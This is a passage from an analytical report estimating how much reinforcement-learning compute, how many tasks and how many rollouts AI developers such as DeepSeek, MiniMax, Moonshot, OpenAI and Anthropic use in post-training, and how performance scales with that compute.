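Xiaomi's costs support the same conclusion. Under the rule, updates need three times as many FLOP as generation, yet Xiaomi spent almost equal amounts on the two, 43.5% and 43.8% of its RL costs. Each FLOP of generation therefore cost about three times as much as a FLOP of weight updates. Discarded rollouts and reprocessed histories probably explain part of the difference.

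Post-training took about 4,000 of the EngGPT2 model's 250,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.6%. Its share of FLOP was probably even smaller, because generation uses hardware inefficiently and so needs more GPU-hours for a given amount of calculation. *EngGPT2* (2026) mistakenly gives this inefficiency as the reason for the small share of GPU-hours.

MiniMax does not specify a unit for M4's 20%. If it is a share of FLOP, and if M4's RL was as inefficient as Olmo 3's, RL would have taken more than four times as many chip-hours as pretraining. That would be hard to reconcile with RL and evaluation taking only 30–40% of the company's research compute. Either the 20% refers to chip time or MiniMax's RL used chips far more efficiently than Olmo 3's did. Some evidence supports the second explanation. MiniMax reports that its chips reached their power limits during RL as well as pretraining, and it designed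 M4 to need a quarter as much memory per token of history as its predecessor. M4's RL also used four-bit arithmetic, which lets suitable chips do more operations per second, so even a share of FLOP would depend on whether MiniMax counted a four-bit operation as a full one.

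## How has the scale changed from one model generation to the next?

Calculating a growth rate requires at least two figures from the same developer in the same unit, but developers often change units between models. The table gives the most useful pair of figures for each of five developers. The pairs for DeepSeek and OpenAI come closest to a fair comparison, though neither is a count of rollouts.

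| Developer | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Zero: RL took 3.8% of pretraining GPU-hours | V3.2: post-training took more than 10% of pretraining cost | At least 2.6 times, but the later figure includes fine-tuning |
| OpenAI | o1: no absolute figure | o3: ten times o1's RL compute | 10 times |
| Moonshot | Before K3: capacity for more than 10,000 sandboxes at once | K3: 51.2 million sandboxes in total | Unknown |
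| MiniMax | M1: 512 GPUs for about three weeks | M4: RL took 20% of pretraining compute | Unknown |
| Qwen | Outside estimate: post-training took about 5% of pretraining compute | SWE-Universe: 807,693 coding tasks | Unknown |

### DeepSeek from R1-Zero to V3.2

The average yearly growth between two figures is

**annual growth = (later figure / earlier figure)^(1 / years)**

DeepSeek published R1-Zero in January 2025 and V3.2 in December 2025, eleven months (0.92 years) apart. For a rise from 3.8% to 10%, the formula gives

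**(10 / 3.8)^(1 / 0.92) = 2.63^1.09 ≈ 2.9**

On this reading, DeepSeek's RL compute grew nearly threefold per year relative to pretraining compute. If both percentages refer to V3's original pretraining run, RL GPU-hours grew at the same rate.

The formula gives an answer for any two numbers, and there is no third number to check that answer against. Modest changes in the assumptions also change the answer a lot.

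| Assumption | Change in share | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.8% to 10% in 11 months | 2.9 times |
| The starting figure includes R1's training and its fine-tuning data | 5.5% to 10% in 11 months | 1.9 times |
| RL was 70% of V3.2's post-training | 3.8% to 7% in 11 months | 1.9 times |
| "More than 10%" meant 15% | 3.8% to 15% in 11 months | 4.5 times |
| The training runs were eight months apart | 3.8% to 10% in 8 months | 4.3 times |

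The second row is probably the fairest comparison, because both of its figures include fine-tuning. If post-training grew 1.9-fold a year from 10% of pretraining, it would match pretraining in mid-2029. If it grew 4.5-fold a year from 15%, it would do so in early 2027. We can't tell from two data points which date is more likely.

The series of percentages can't be directly extended past V3.2, because a figure for V4 would depend on whether it included the RL of all the specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into it.

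Some other DeepSeek figures can't be compared across generations. R1-Zero's settings imply about 208,000 distinct questions (10,400 steps × 32 questions / 1.6 passes), none of which needed tools. DeepSeek's list for V3.2 has 85,267 tasks but leaves out questions that need no tools, so the lower number doesn't show that the total fell.

V3.2 trained on 24,667 software-repository tasks. Huang and colleagues report that in one week of early 2026, DeepSeek's platform served 102,171 task-specific workspaces in containers and 53,590 in virtual machines. The total is more than six times V3.2's count, but comparing the two may overstate the growth in training because the platform's figure also covers evaluation and possibly several models.

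### Moonshot: concurrent sandboxes, then a total

In January 2026, the analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that Moonshot's infrastructure could run more than 10,000 instances at once. Six months later, Moonshot reported a cumulative total of 51.2 million sandboxes for K3.

Moonshot's total of 51.2 million sandboxes is about 5,000 times its figure of 10,000 running at once, but it could have reached that total without adding capacity. With 10,000 running at once, it would take about 55 days if each sandbox lasted 15.5 minutes, the median for DeepSeek's virtual machines, or 14 months if each lasted two hours. Moonshot probably did expand its capacity, but we can't tell from these two figures.

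K3.1 Pro, released in autumn 2026, is a further-trained version of K3, which would make the two models ideal for a comparison. Kimi, Moonshot's product brand, said in its launch post that K3.1 Pro had "substantially larger post-training compute". That could mean 1.5 times as much or ten times as much, and it's unclear whether the larger amount includes the training K3 had already received.

The same post describes joint RL across "hundreds of downstream domains", whereas Moonshot divided K3's RL into three domains. One of those three was "general", so Moonshot can't have meant the same thing by "domain" both times, and the number of domains doesn't measure growth either.

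### MiniMax: GPU time, environments, then a share

MiniMax's figures for M1, M2.5 and M4 use different units. According to systems-analysis.ru, a reference site, the full RL run for M1 in 2025 used 512 H800 GPUs for about three weeks, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, at an estimated rental cost of $534,700 (roughly $2 per GPU-hour). For M2.5, released in February 2026, MiniMax reported training in "hundreds of thousands of complex real-world environments". For M4, it gave RL compute as a percentage of pretraining.

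Training on more environments doesn't necessarily take more GPU time. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes Forge, the company's RL software, which runs agents and trains the model in separate programs so that each side can expand independently. MiniMax could have added environments for M2.5 and run fewer attempts in each.

MiniMax's RL compute almost certainly rose from M1 to M4. M1's RL took 258,000 GPU-hours. M4's RL took a fifth of its pretraining compute, so it exceeded M1's if pretraining took more than 1.3 million GPU-hours on similar chips. DeepSeek used twice that many GPU-hours to pretrain V3, a much smaller model than M4. The size of the increase depends on M4's pretraining hours, which these figures don't include.

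### OpenAI and Qwen, and a misleading pair from Microsoft

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and o3 four months later. A tenfold rise over those four months works out to a 1,000-fold rise per year. Measured from o1-preview, the early version released in September 2024, it works out to about a 50-fold rise per year. Neither is a sensible forecast, because both extrapolate a steady trend from one jump between products.

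OpenAI has since published few figures about its RL. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and they attribute 18 months of improvement to post-training and larger-scale RL. If they are right about the base model, RL compute probably kept rising after o3, but the improvement doesn't show by how much, because better tasks and training methods would also have helped.

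In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that Qwen's post-training used around 5% as much compute as its pretraining, but they didn't explain how they arrived at the figure. The following month, the Qwen team published its count of 807,693 coding tasks. These figures can't show how the scale changed between model generations because they measure different things, compute and number of tasks.

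Rollout counts can be worked out for two Microsoft models, but sharing a unit is not enough to make them comparable. Epoch AI's May 2025 article *How far can reasoning models scale* reports that the small model Phi-4-reasoning was trained with reinforcement learning for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each, which works out to 46,080 rollouts. If the 2026 science and mathematics run for MAI-Thinking-1 lasted 2,000 steps, it had at least 14 million rollouts, about 300 times as many.

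Most of that difference arises because the two projects were of different kinds. Phi-4-reasoning has 14 billion parameters and was trained first on worked solutions written by an OpenAI model, then with a little RL at the end. MAI-Thinking-1 has 1 trillion parameters, and its specialists went through very long RL runs. A fair comparison across generations would use successive models with similar roles.

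### Rollouts have become longer

Rollout counts can also understate growth, because a typical rollout has become longer. DeepSeek's cap on answer length rose 64-fold from DeepSeekMath in 2024 to the end of R1-Zero's training about a year later, though average answer length may have grown by a different factor.

Moonshot's papers suggest a similar change but don't give averages. *Kimi K2* (2025) compares K2 with other "non-thinking" models, which answer without first writing out long reasoning. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes newer models, including K2-Thinking, as capable of long sequences of reasoning and actions. The abstract of *Kimi K3* refers to "million-token agentic RL".

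The most specific claim about the growth rate comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that sells RL tasks. They put the average transcript on SWE-bench Verified at about 20,000 tokens. In their experience, the newest tasks used in frontier training already averaged about 100,000 tokens per transcript. They cited an Epoch AI observation that transcripts were growing fivefold a year, and expected an RL task to take around half a million tokens by about August 2026.

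The 20,000 and 100,000 figures don't by themselves show growth over time, because one describes a benchmark that was already a year old and the other describes harder tasks built for training. Erdil and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the conclusion, since they argue that long, expensive rollouts justify spending thousands of dollars on each task. They assume 64 rollouts per task "as in the DeepSeek-R1 training run", but DeepSeek reports 16. With 16 rollouts, their estimate of $480 in compute per task per run falls to $120.

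Xiaomi reported in October 2026 that MiMo-V2.6-Pro's rollouts averaged between 108,000 and 147,000 tokens, depending on the step. That is far longer than anything R1-Zero could write, but only about a quarter of the half-million tokens predicted for two months earlier. The comparison is rough and doesn't refute the prediction, because Xiaomi's figures cover one Chinese developer's mix of coding, design and other tasks, while the prediction was about American frontier laboratories, whose rollouts may be longer. Still, the figures show that a trillion-parameter model released in late 2026 could be trained on rollouts close to the 2025 figure.

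Academic experiments remain shorter still. Yang and colleagues limited each rollout to 40 turns and 32,000 tokens in their October 2026 experiments.

Suppose a developer trains two successive models with 1 million rollouts each, and the average rollout length rises from 20,000 tokens for the first to 100,000 for the second. The table shows the compute for each under the rule from the previous section, assuming both have the active parameters and attention design of Xiaomi's model.

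| Quantity | Earlier model | Later model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 1 million | 1 million | None |
| Average tokens per rollout | 20,000 | 100,000 | 5 times |
| Total tokens | 20 billion | 100 billion | 5 times |
| Compute without attention | 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP | 5 times |
| Compute with attention | 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5.0 × 10²² FLOP | 6.8 times |

Compute grows faster than the number of tokens when attention is included. The number of rollouts alone would not show any change.

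The number of rollouts can fall even as RL compute grows. If compute grew 2.9-fold in a year and rollout length grew fivefold, a developer using the same model and methods could run only 58% as many rollouts. Those rates come from different sources, so this is only an illustration.

Efficiency gains mean that the same amount of compute can produce more or longer rollouts than it did a generation earlier. Measuring scale in GPU-hours or FLOP will therefore understate the growth in tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a small add-on network that drafts five tokens at a time for the main model to check, which speeds up both rollouts and answers to customers. MiniMax reports that M3 uses one-twentieth of the previous generation's compute per token at a context of 1 million tokens.

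MiniMax trained M3 with simulated users who clarify their requirements, discuss solutions and switch tasks within one session. Such a session could count as a single rollout, even though it includes several requests that an older system would have treated separately.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a limit within a year

In an early forecast from May 2025, Epoch AI argued that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". Its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

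OpenAI had not published the starting level for the forecast, so Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1 as a guide. It relied on an earlier estimate by Erdil that R1's RL generated about 2 trillion tokens and took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of V3's pretraining compute. DeepSeek's settings show that this estimate was much too high. R1-Zero's length caps allowed at most 211 billion tokens, and R1's own training took less than half as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's.

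RL compute can keep growing quickly for longer if it starts from a lower level. Epoch AI put the largest training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times its estimate for R1's RL training. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would close that gap in about nine months. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 5,000 tokens, its RL took only about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and closing the gap at the same rate would take nearly 17 months. Leading American laboratories may have started from a higher level, as Epoch AI pointed out, so its one-year estimate could still have been right for them.

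The evidence since then is mixed, but two cases fit the forecast that RL would catch up quickly. In July 2025, two months after the article, xAI presented Grok 4 as having used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, though its chart had no units. Cursor later said that its RL for Composer 1.5 had used more compute than pretraining the underlying model, but it was building on an existing base model.

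Other developers stayed well below that level. DeepSeek reported more than 10% for all of V3.2's post-training, and MiniMax reported 20% for M4's RL a year later. If DeepSeek's share had grown tenfold every four months after R1-Zero, RL would have used about 21 times as much compute as pretraining by the time V3.2 came out. Kourabi and Patel estimated that Google used less than 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They thought Google had raised the amount for Gemini 3 but was still using little compared with its rivals.

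The prediction that growth would slow is much safer. If OpenAI's RL compute had kept growing at the pace of the jump from o1 to o3, it would have increased tenfold five times in the 20 months from o3's release in April 2025 to December 2026. An RL run that cost $1 million at the start would have cost $100 billion at the end. Growth must therefore have slowed, though OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would show when.

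Capabilities don't show a matching slowdown. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Growth in RL compute could still have slowed if other improvements made up the difference. OpenAI's pretraining results improved much faster from early 2026, and the May 2025 article acknowledged that data and algorithms might keep progress going.

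That article also warned that experiments might use far more compute than the final RL run. This was later true of Olmo 3, whose RL development used 11 GPU-hours for every GPU-hour in the final runs.

### Developers choose which figures to publish

Any growth rate calculated from public figures also depends on which generations developers choose to publish figures for. Suppose RL compute grows by factors of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10 over five generations, and the developer announces only the last. The average growth per generation is about 3.2 times, but the only public figure is 10. OpenAI's tenfold rise and Cursor's twentyfold rise are both large enough to advertise at a launch, while a developer would have little reason to advertise a rise of 20%.

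M1's cost of $534,700 attracted interest because it was low, while M4's 20% is notable because it is high. If developers publicize low cost one year and large scale the next, the published figures will show faster growth than there was.

Outside estimates offer a partial check because they include companies with less impressive figures. Google reported only that its RL compute had increased for Gemini 2.5, and Kourabi and Patel's estimate for that model is among the lowest for a leading laboratory. xAI, which published a chart, claimed the highest share of compute used for RL. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the idea that companies are less likely to disclose small numbers.

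Generations also become hard to compare when a developer changes what it reports. Xiaomi listed 120,000 coding tasks for MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026, but in October it gave only percentages of a task mix for MiMo-V2.6. The later model's coding pool may therefore be larger or smaller than the earlier one.

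## Can outsiders estimate the numbers that are withheld?

Closed developers don't publish how many tasks or rollouts they use, but outsiders can make rough estimates from press reports about their spending. One method divides a developer's budget for environments by the price of a task to estimate the number of tasks. The other estimates the compute cost of the rollouts for one task, then checks whether the developer could have paid for them. Together, these methods suggest 160 million to 1.6 billion rollouts for a year of Anthropic's task purchases. Other reasonable assumptions lower the bottom of that range to about 10 million. All these figures exclude tasks that Anthropic built itself.

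### Dividing a budget by the price of a task

In September 2025, The Information reported, in *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’*, that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A price of $20,000 is possible for an especially complex software task, but rare. The division is simple:

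- **At $2,000 per task:** $1 billion / $2,000 = 500,000 tasks
- **At $200 per task:** $1 billion / $200 = 5 million tasks

The price range has reasonable support, since a founder who sells environments and a researcher at a newer AI laboratory both gave it. The budget is much less certain, because The Information reported only that Anthropic had discussed it, and the company may have spent more or less. ForkLog, a news site, describes the plan as a rumour and gives the amount as "up to" $1 billion to build and operate virtual applications, and any money spent on operating them would not buy tasks.

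Environments can also cost extra. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a replica website at about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. If the developer pays for environments and tasks separately,

**tasks = budget / (price per task + price per environment / tasks per environment)**

Suppose each task costs $1,000. A $20,000 website with 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each, so $1 billion buys about 909,000 tasks instead of 1 million. A $300,000 replica with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each, which reduces the number to 500,000. If the same replica has only 30 tasks, the number falls to about 91,000. Developers can reuse a replica for later models, so this cost is highest in the first year.

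Exclusive contracts could lower the count further. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, and Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic often gives new suppliers exclusive contracts. If $200 to $2,000 is the non-exclusive price, an exclusive task costs $800 to $10,000, and $1 billion buys 100,000 to 1.25 million. But if some interviewees already had exclusive deals in mind, as they may have, this adjustment would count the premium twice.

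A small part of the budget pays for benchmarks. An employee of one supplier said requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one, so leaving benchmarks out would lower the count by less than 10%. Developers also use purchased environments to produce examples for fine-tuning, and suppliers often don't know how much of their work goes to fine-tuning and how much to RL.

Tasks that laboratories build themselves add to the total. Anthropic has advertised jobs building environments, and one founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house. Kourabi and Patel expect the laboratories to turn code repositories into tasks automatically, as the Qwen team did to produce 807,693 coding tasks. Such tasks may cost far less than $200 each. An estimate based on the budget for outside purchases could therefore be right about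 the number of purchased tasks and still miss most of the tasks used in training.

### Later evidence about spending

The most direct later estimate is far below $1 billion. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (January 2026) puts Anthropic's spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments at "tens of millions" of dollars a year and projects that it will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If "tens of millions" means $20 million to $90 million, spending in 2026 would be $60 million to $450 million, which would buy between 30,000 and 2.25 million tasks at the same task prices.

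According to the venture capital firm Mayfield, it and Wing VC both invested in Bespoke Labs, which builds environments. That gives Wing VC more reason to exaggerate the market than to understate it, so its low estimate is fairly credible. However, the estimate covers only two kinds of environment, and The Information's figure may cover more.

Estimating from typical contract sizes gives a similar result. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, and a founder told Barber and Denain that contracts are often worth seven figures a quarter or more. Twelve contracts of $1 million to $9 million a quarter come to $48 million to $432 million a year. To reach $1 billion, the twelve companies would need to average about $21 million a quarter each. That would be difficult, since almost all such companies have fewer than 20 employees. Anthropic could more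 easily spend that much with large data suppliers, such as Mercor and Surge, which also sell environments.

茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, cites a report by The Information that Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. At that rate, those developers together would pay Mercor about $1.1 billion a year for training data and evaluation of every kind, slightly more than Anthropic's reported $1 billion budget for environments alone.

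Task prices may also have risen since January. Recruiters now offer lawyers up to $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue. At that share and a $400 hourly rate, $2,000 for a task would cover just over three hours of a lawyer's time, including any time spent checking the grader. A developer that wants longer professional tasks will probably get fewer than 500,000 of them for $1 billion.

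### What it costs to train on one task

The second method starts with a calculation that Erdil and colleagues published in August 2025 for their company, Mechanize:

1. One rollout of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens costs $7.50.
2. A group of 64 rollouts for one task costs 64 × $7.50 = $480.
3. A developer that uses the task in five training runs spends 5 × $480 = $2,400.

The calculation implies 320 rollouts over the life of a task (64 × 5). None of its inputs is a measurement of Anthropic's training. The $15 is what xAI charged customers for output from Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat it as an opportunity cost, because xAI could have sold the computing power to customers instead of using it for RL. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast of rollout length a year later. Erdil and colleagues assumed five runs, including both research and production runs, and call that number conservative.

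With the group size of 16 that DeepSeek reported, a task would have 80 rollouts in all, at a total cost of $600.

Mechanize sells RL tasks, so it has a commercial interest in a high estimate. It also reportedly works with Anthropic, according to *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025). Barber and Denain also use the $2,400 figure, but they cite Mechanize for it, so they don't provide a second estimate.

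### The dispute over the cost of a rollout

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated a much lower cost. In a passage that a reader quotes on Redwood Research's blog, he wrote that RL on a hard agentic software task might cost $10 to $1,000 in compute, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. After seeing Mechanize's article, he said he agreed with its direction but thought it overstated spending on the average environment within a year by perhaps ten times or more.

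Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the two sides roughly agree on the number of rollouts, since 320 falls between 100 and 1,000. They disagree about the cost of each rollout. Mechanize's figure of $7.50 is 7.5 to 75 times Greenblatt's. Greenblatt's main reasons for the difference were that developers also train on many smaller tasks, which don't need 500,000 tokens, and that the price charged to customers includes a markup over the cost of computing, which could easily account for a factor of three. He accepted that the gap would be smaller for the hardest software tasks.

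Removing a threefold markup lowers Mechanize's cost per rollout to $2.50. An outsider comparing RL with a developer's reported compute expenses should use this lower figure, which reflects the cost of the chips. The markup should stay in if a developer is deciding whether to use chips for RL or for paying customers, since it accounts for the revenue the developer would give up.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro provides a rough check that doesn't use customer prices. Under the rule for converting tokens into compute, its average rollout of 128,000 tokens takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to generate and learn from. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $0.08 at the GPU efficiency of Olmo 3's pretraining, or $1.70 at the much lower efficiency of its RL. A rollout of 500,000 tokens would cost about $0.30 to $6.60, not counting the extra cost of attention. Greenblatt's figures fit efficient training on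 fairly short rollouts. Mechanize's figure is closer to the cost of inefficient training on long rollouts, or of training a larger model.

A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected that Greenblatt's total was 10 to 100 times too low. The reader expected about 100 training steps with around 100 rollouts in each, or 10,000 rollouts. That total is reasonable for a whole environment with many tasks but high for a single task, because training normally moves to other tasks at each step. Greenblatt's estimate was for one hard task, so the disagreement may come partly from the ambiguity of "environment".

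### Combining the two methods

If each of the 500,000 to 5 million tasks has 320 rollouts, the total is 160 million to 1.6 billion rollouts. These would cost $1.2 billion to $12 billion at Mechanize's figure of $7.50 per rollout, or $16 million to $1.6 billion at Greenblatt's $0.10 to $1. The inputs to these estimates and the budgets available to check them are for several different companies.

| Input | Value | What it describes |
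|---|---|---|
| Environment budget | Over $1 billion in a year | Anthropic's discussions in 2025 |
| Price of a task | $200–$2,000 | Several unnamed buyers and sellers |
| Price of tokens | $15 per million | xAI's charge to customers for Grok 4 |
| Rollout length | 500,000 tokens | Mechanize's forecast for leading laboratories |
| Group size | 64 | Mechanize's figure for DeepSeek-R1, which used 16 |
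| Uses of each task | 5 | Mechanize's assumption |
| Research compute | About $19 billion in 2026 | A projection for OpenAI |
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.945 billion in half a year | Anthropic's reported expense |

The last figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), an article on the company's stock-market filing, and covers the first half of 2026. Doubling it gives $17.9 billion a year, but it is unclear how much of that went to training rather than serving customers. The $12 billion at the top of the combined estimate would be two-thirds of the total, leaving only a third for pretraining, experiments and serving customers.

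The top of the estimate looks even less plausible against the company's 2025 accounts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, which implies company-wide operating costs of about $12.6 billion. At $7.50 each, 1.6 billion rollouts would cost $12 billion. Anthropic might spread a task's five uses over several years, which would lower the annual cost, but the figure is still hard to believe, so either there were fewer rollouts or each one cost less.

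Outsiders can also start from compute and estimate the number of tasks. If Anthropic spent 10% of its $17.9 billion on RL for these tasks, it had about $1.8 billion for rollouts. The 10% is an assumption, because Anthropic hasn't published the share of its compute that goes to RL.

| Cost per rollout | Rollouts for $1.8 billion | Tasks, at 320 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|
| $7.50 (Mechanize) | 240 million | 750,000 |
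| $1 (Greenblatt, high) | 1.8 billion | 5.6 million |
| $0.10 (Greenblatt, low) | 18 billion | 56 million |

The estimate based on spending was 0.5 to 5 million tasks, so the two methods give the same result if a rollout costs between about $1.10 and $11. This weakly favours Mechanize's figure over Greenblatt's. If RL used 2% of the compute budget, the matching cost would be $0.22 to $2.20, mostly within or close to Greenblatt's range. Anthropic could also have made more than 320 attempts at each task or built millions of tasks in-house, and either would lower the matching cost.

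Greenblatt expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, because they can buy more chips from an established industry but can't expand the supply of good environments as quickly. At that ratio, spending $1 billion on environments would imply spending $10 billion on RL compute, more than half of Anthropic's $17.9 billion. Wing VC's range of $60 million to $450 million would imply $0.6 billion to $4.5 billion, or 3–25% of the $17.9 billion, which is more plausible. So either Anthropic spent well under $1 billion on environments, or its spending on them was much more than a tenth of its spending on RL compute.

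Outsiders can compare two projections of OpenAI's 2025 spending. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments that year, rising to $8 billion by 2030. Barber and Denain describe the $19 billion projection for research compute in 2026 as roughly double the 2025 figure, which would make 2025 about $9.5 billion. OpenAI's planned spending on experts and environments was therefore about a tenth of its research compute. Research compute also includes pretraining and experiments, so this spending must have been more than a tenth of RL compute alone. If the whole $1 billion had bought tasks at $200 each, training on them at Mechanize's cost per task would have required $12 billion, more than OpenAI's entire research compute spending for the year.

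The next table shows how far the estimate for Anthropic moves when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumptions | Tasks | Rollouts | Compute at $7.50 per rollout | Compute at $1 per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion budget, 320 rollouts per task | 0.5–5 million | 160 million–1.6 billion | $1.2–12 billion | $0.16–1.6 billion |
| All contracts exclusive | 0.1–1.25 million | 32–400 million | $0.24–3 billion | $0.03–0.4 billion |
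| DeepSeek's group size of 16 | 0.5–5 million | 40–400 million | $0.3–3 billion | $0.04–0.4 billion |
| Wing VC's spending estimate | 0.03–2.25 million | 10–720 million | $0.07–5.4 billion | $0.01–0.7 billion |

The highest number of rollouts in the table is about 170 times the lowest. With an error range this wide, outsiders can't tell from spending whether Anthropic's models had more RL rollouts than an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.

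### Testing the method on Kimi K3

Kimi K3 allows a partial test because Moonshot published two counts for it, 1.5 million images and 51.2 million sandboxes. Moonshot's spending on tasks is unknown, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, with no separate figure for environments. That averages about $83 million per laboratory.

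Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) gives a smaller total of 1 to 2 billion yuan (about $150 million to $300 million) for China's whole core budget for high-end training data. The two totals conflict unless the Chinese figure leaves out most purchases from American companies. Prices look similar in the two countries. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete work process. These prices are for recordings rather than tasks with graders, but they fall largely within Barber and Denain's range.

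If Moonshot spent the average of $83 million entirely on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, it would have bought roughly 42,000 to 420,000 tasks. If each of K3's 1.5 million images held one task, this estimate would be 4 to 36 times too low. Buying 1.5 million tasks would have cost at least $300 million, as much as the top of Huxiu's estimate for the whole country. Moonshot must therefore have obtained most of its images more cheaply, probably by building them automatically from existing software. A similar estimate for Anthropic could also miss its in-house tasks.

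Mechanize's figure of 320 rollouts per task is too high for K3 if each image corresponds to one task. It would give 1.5 million images × 320 = 480 million rollouts, but K3 had at most 51.2 million agentic rollouts if each ran in its own sandbox. Even a single group of 64 rollouts per image would give 96 million. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Mechanize, because Moonshot may reuse the tasks for later models, and some images may have been used only for evaluation.

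Multiplying the estimated 42,000 to 420,000 purchased tasks by 320 rollouts per task gives about 13 million to 130 million rollouts. K3's maximum of 51.2 million falls within that range, as would a maximum of 25.6 million if every rollout used two sandboxes. The method gets the total about right because it counts too few tasks but too many rollouts per task, and these errors partly cancel out. They might not cancel out for a developer that buys more of its tasks or repeats them more often.

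## Do more rollouts or environments make a better model?

More rollouts usually make a model better, but the gains shrink and eventually stop. Where they stop depends on the base model, the training method and the tasks. In the one study that varied environments, tasks and attempts separately, adding environments helped most and repeating attempts at the same tasks helped least. A forecaster could therefore infer little about a model's ability from even an exact rollout count without knowing these other details.

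### The curve of performance against compute

The largest public study of how RL scales is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems, and held back 1,000 of the problems for testing. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times. The average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

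$$R(C) = R_0 + (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the compute used for RL, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The table shows how much of the possible gain a model has made at different amounts of compute.

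| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of gain if B = 1 | Share of gain if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 94% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |

The fitted value of B for the study's best recipe was about 2. At that value, doubling the number of rollouts improves performance a lot near the middle of the curve but very little at four times C_mid.

The longest run took 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. Its total number of rollouts is unclear because two passages imply different batch sizes. One gives 2,048 prompts per step, which at 16 answers each would make 242 million rollouts. The other describes the larger batches as 2.5 times the usual 768 rollouts, which suggests 2,048 rollouts per step and about 15 million in total. The lower total would be nearly three times R1-Zero's, or about 290 attempts per training problem. Since the set of problems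 stayed the same, the curve shows the effect of more rollouts without new tasks.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model with 17 billion active parameters, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000. But these predictions cover only a two- to threefold increase in compute, while OpenAI's increase from o1 to o3 was tenfold. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curves don't predict how well a model will do on other kinds of work.

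### What sets the ceiling and what sets the speed

Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate. Larger batches had the same effect. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving even while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising. The larger base model, Scout, also surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth as much RL compute.

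Other choices mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. For example, keeping the machines that generate rollouts running during weight updates reduced idle time, so the model reached roughly the same ceiling with less compute.

The division between ceiling and speed is not always clear. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by adding more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer to their starting recipe. When they removed it from the finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well. Three repeats of the finished recipe suggested a margin of error of 0.02 for the ceiling, so small differences between recipes may be due to chance.

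A method that is ahead early can end up behind, as the runs with small batches and short answers did. A forecaster who compares two developers at low compute could therefore misjudge which will end up ahead.

### More tasks or more attempts at each

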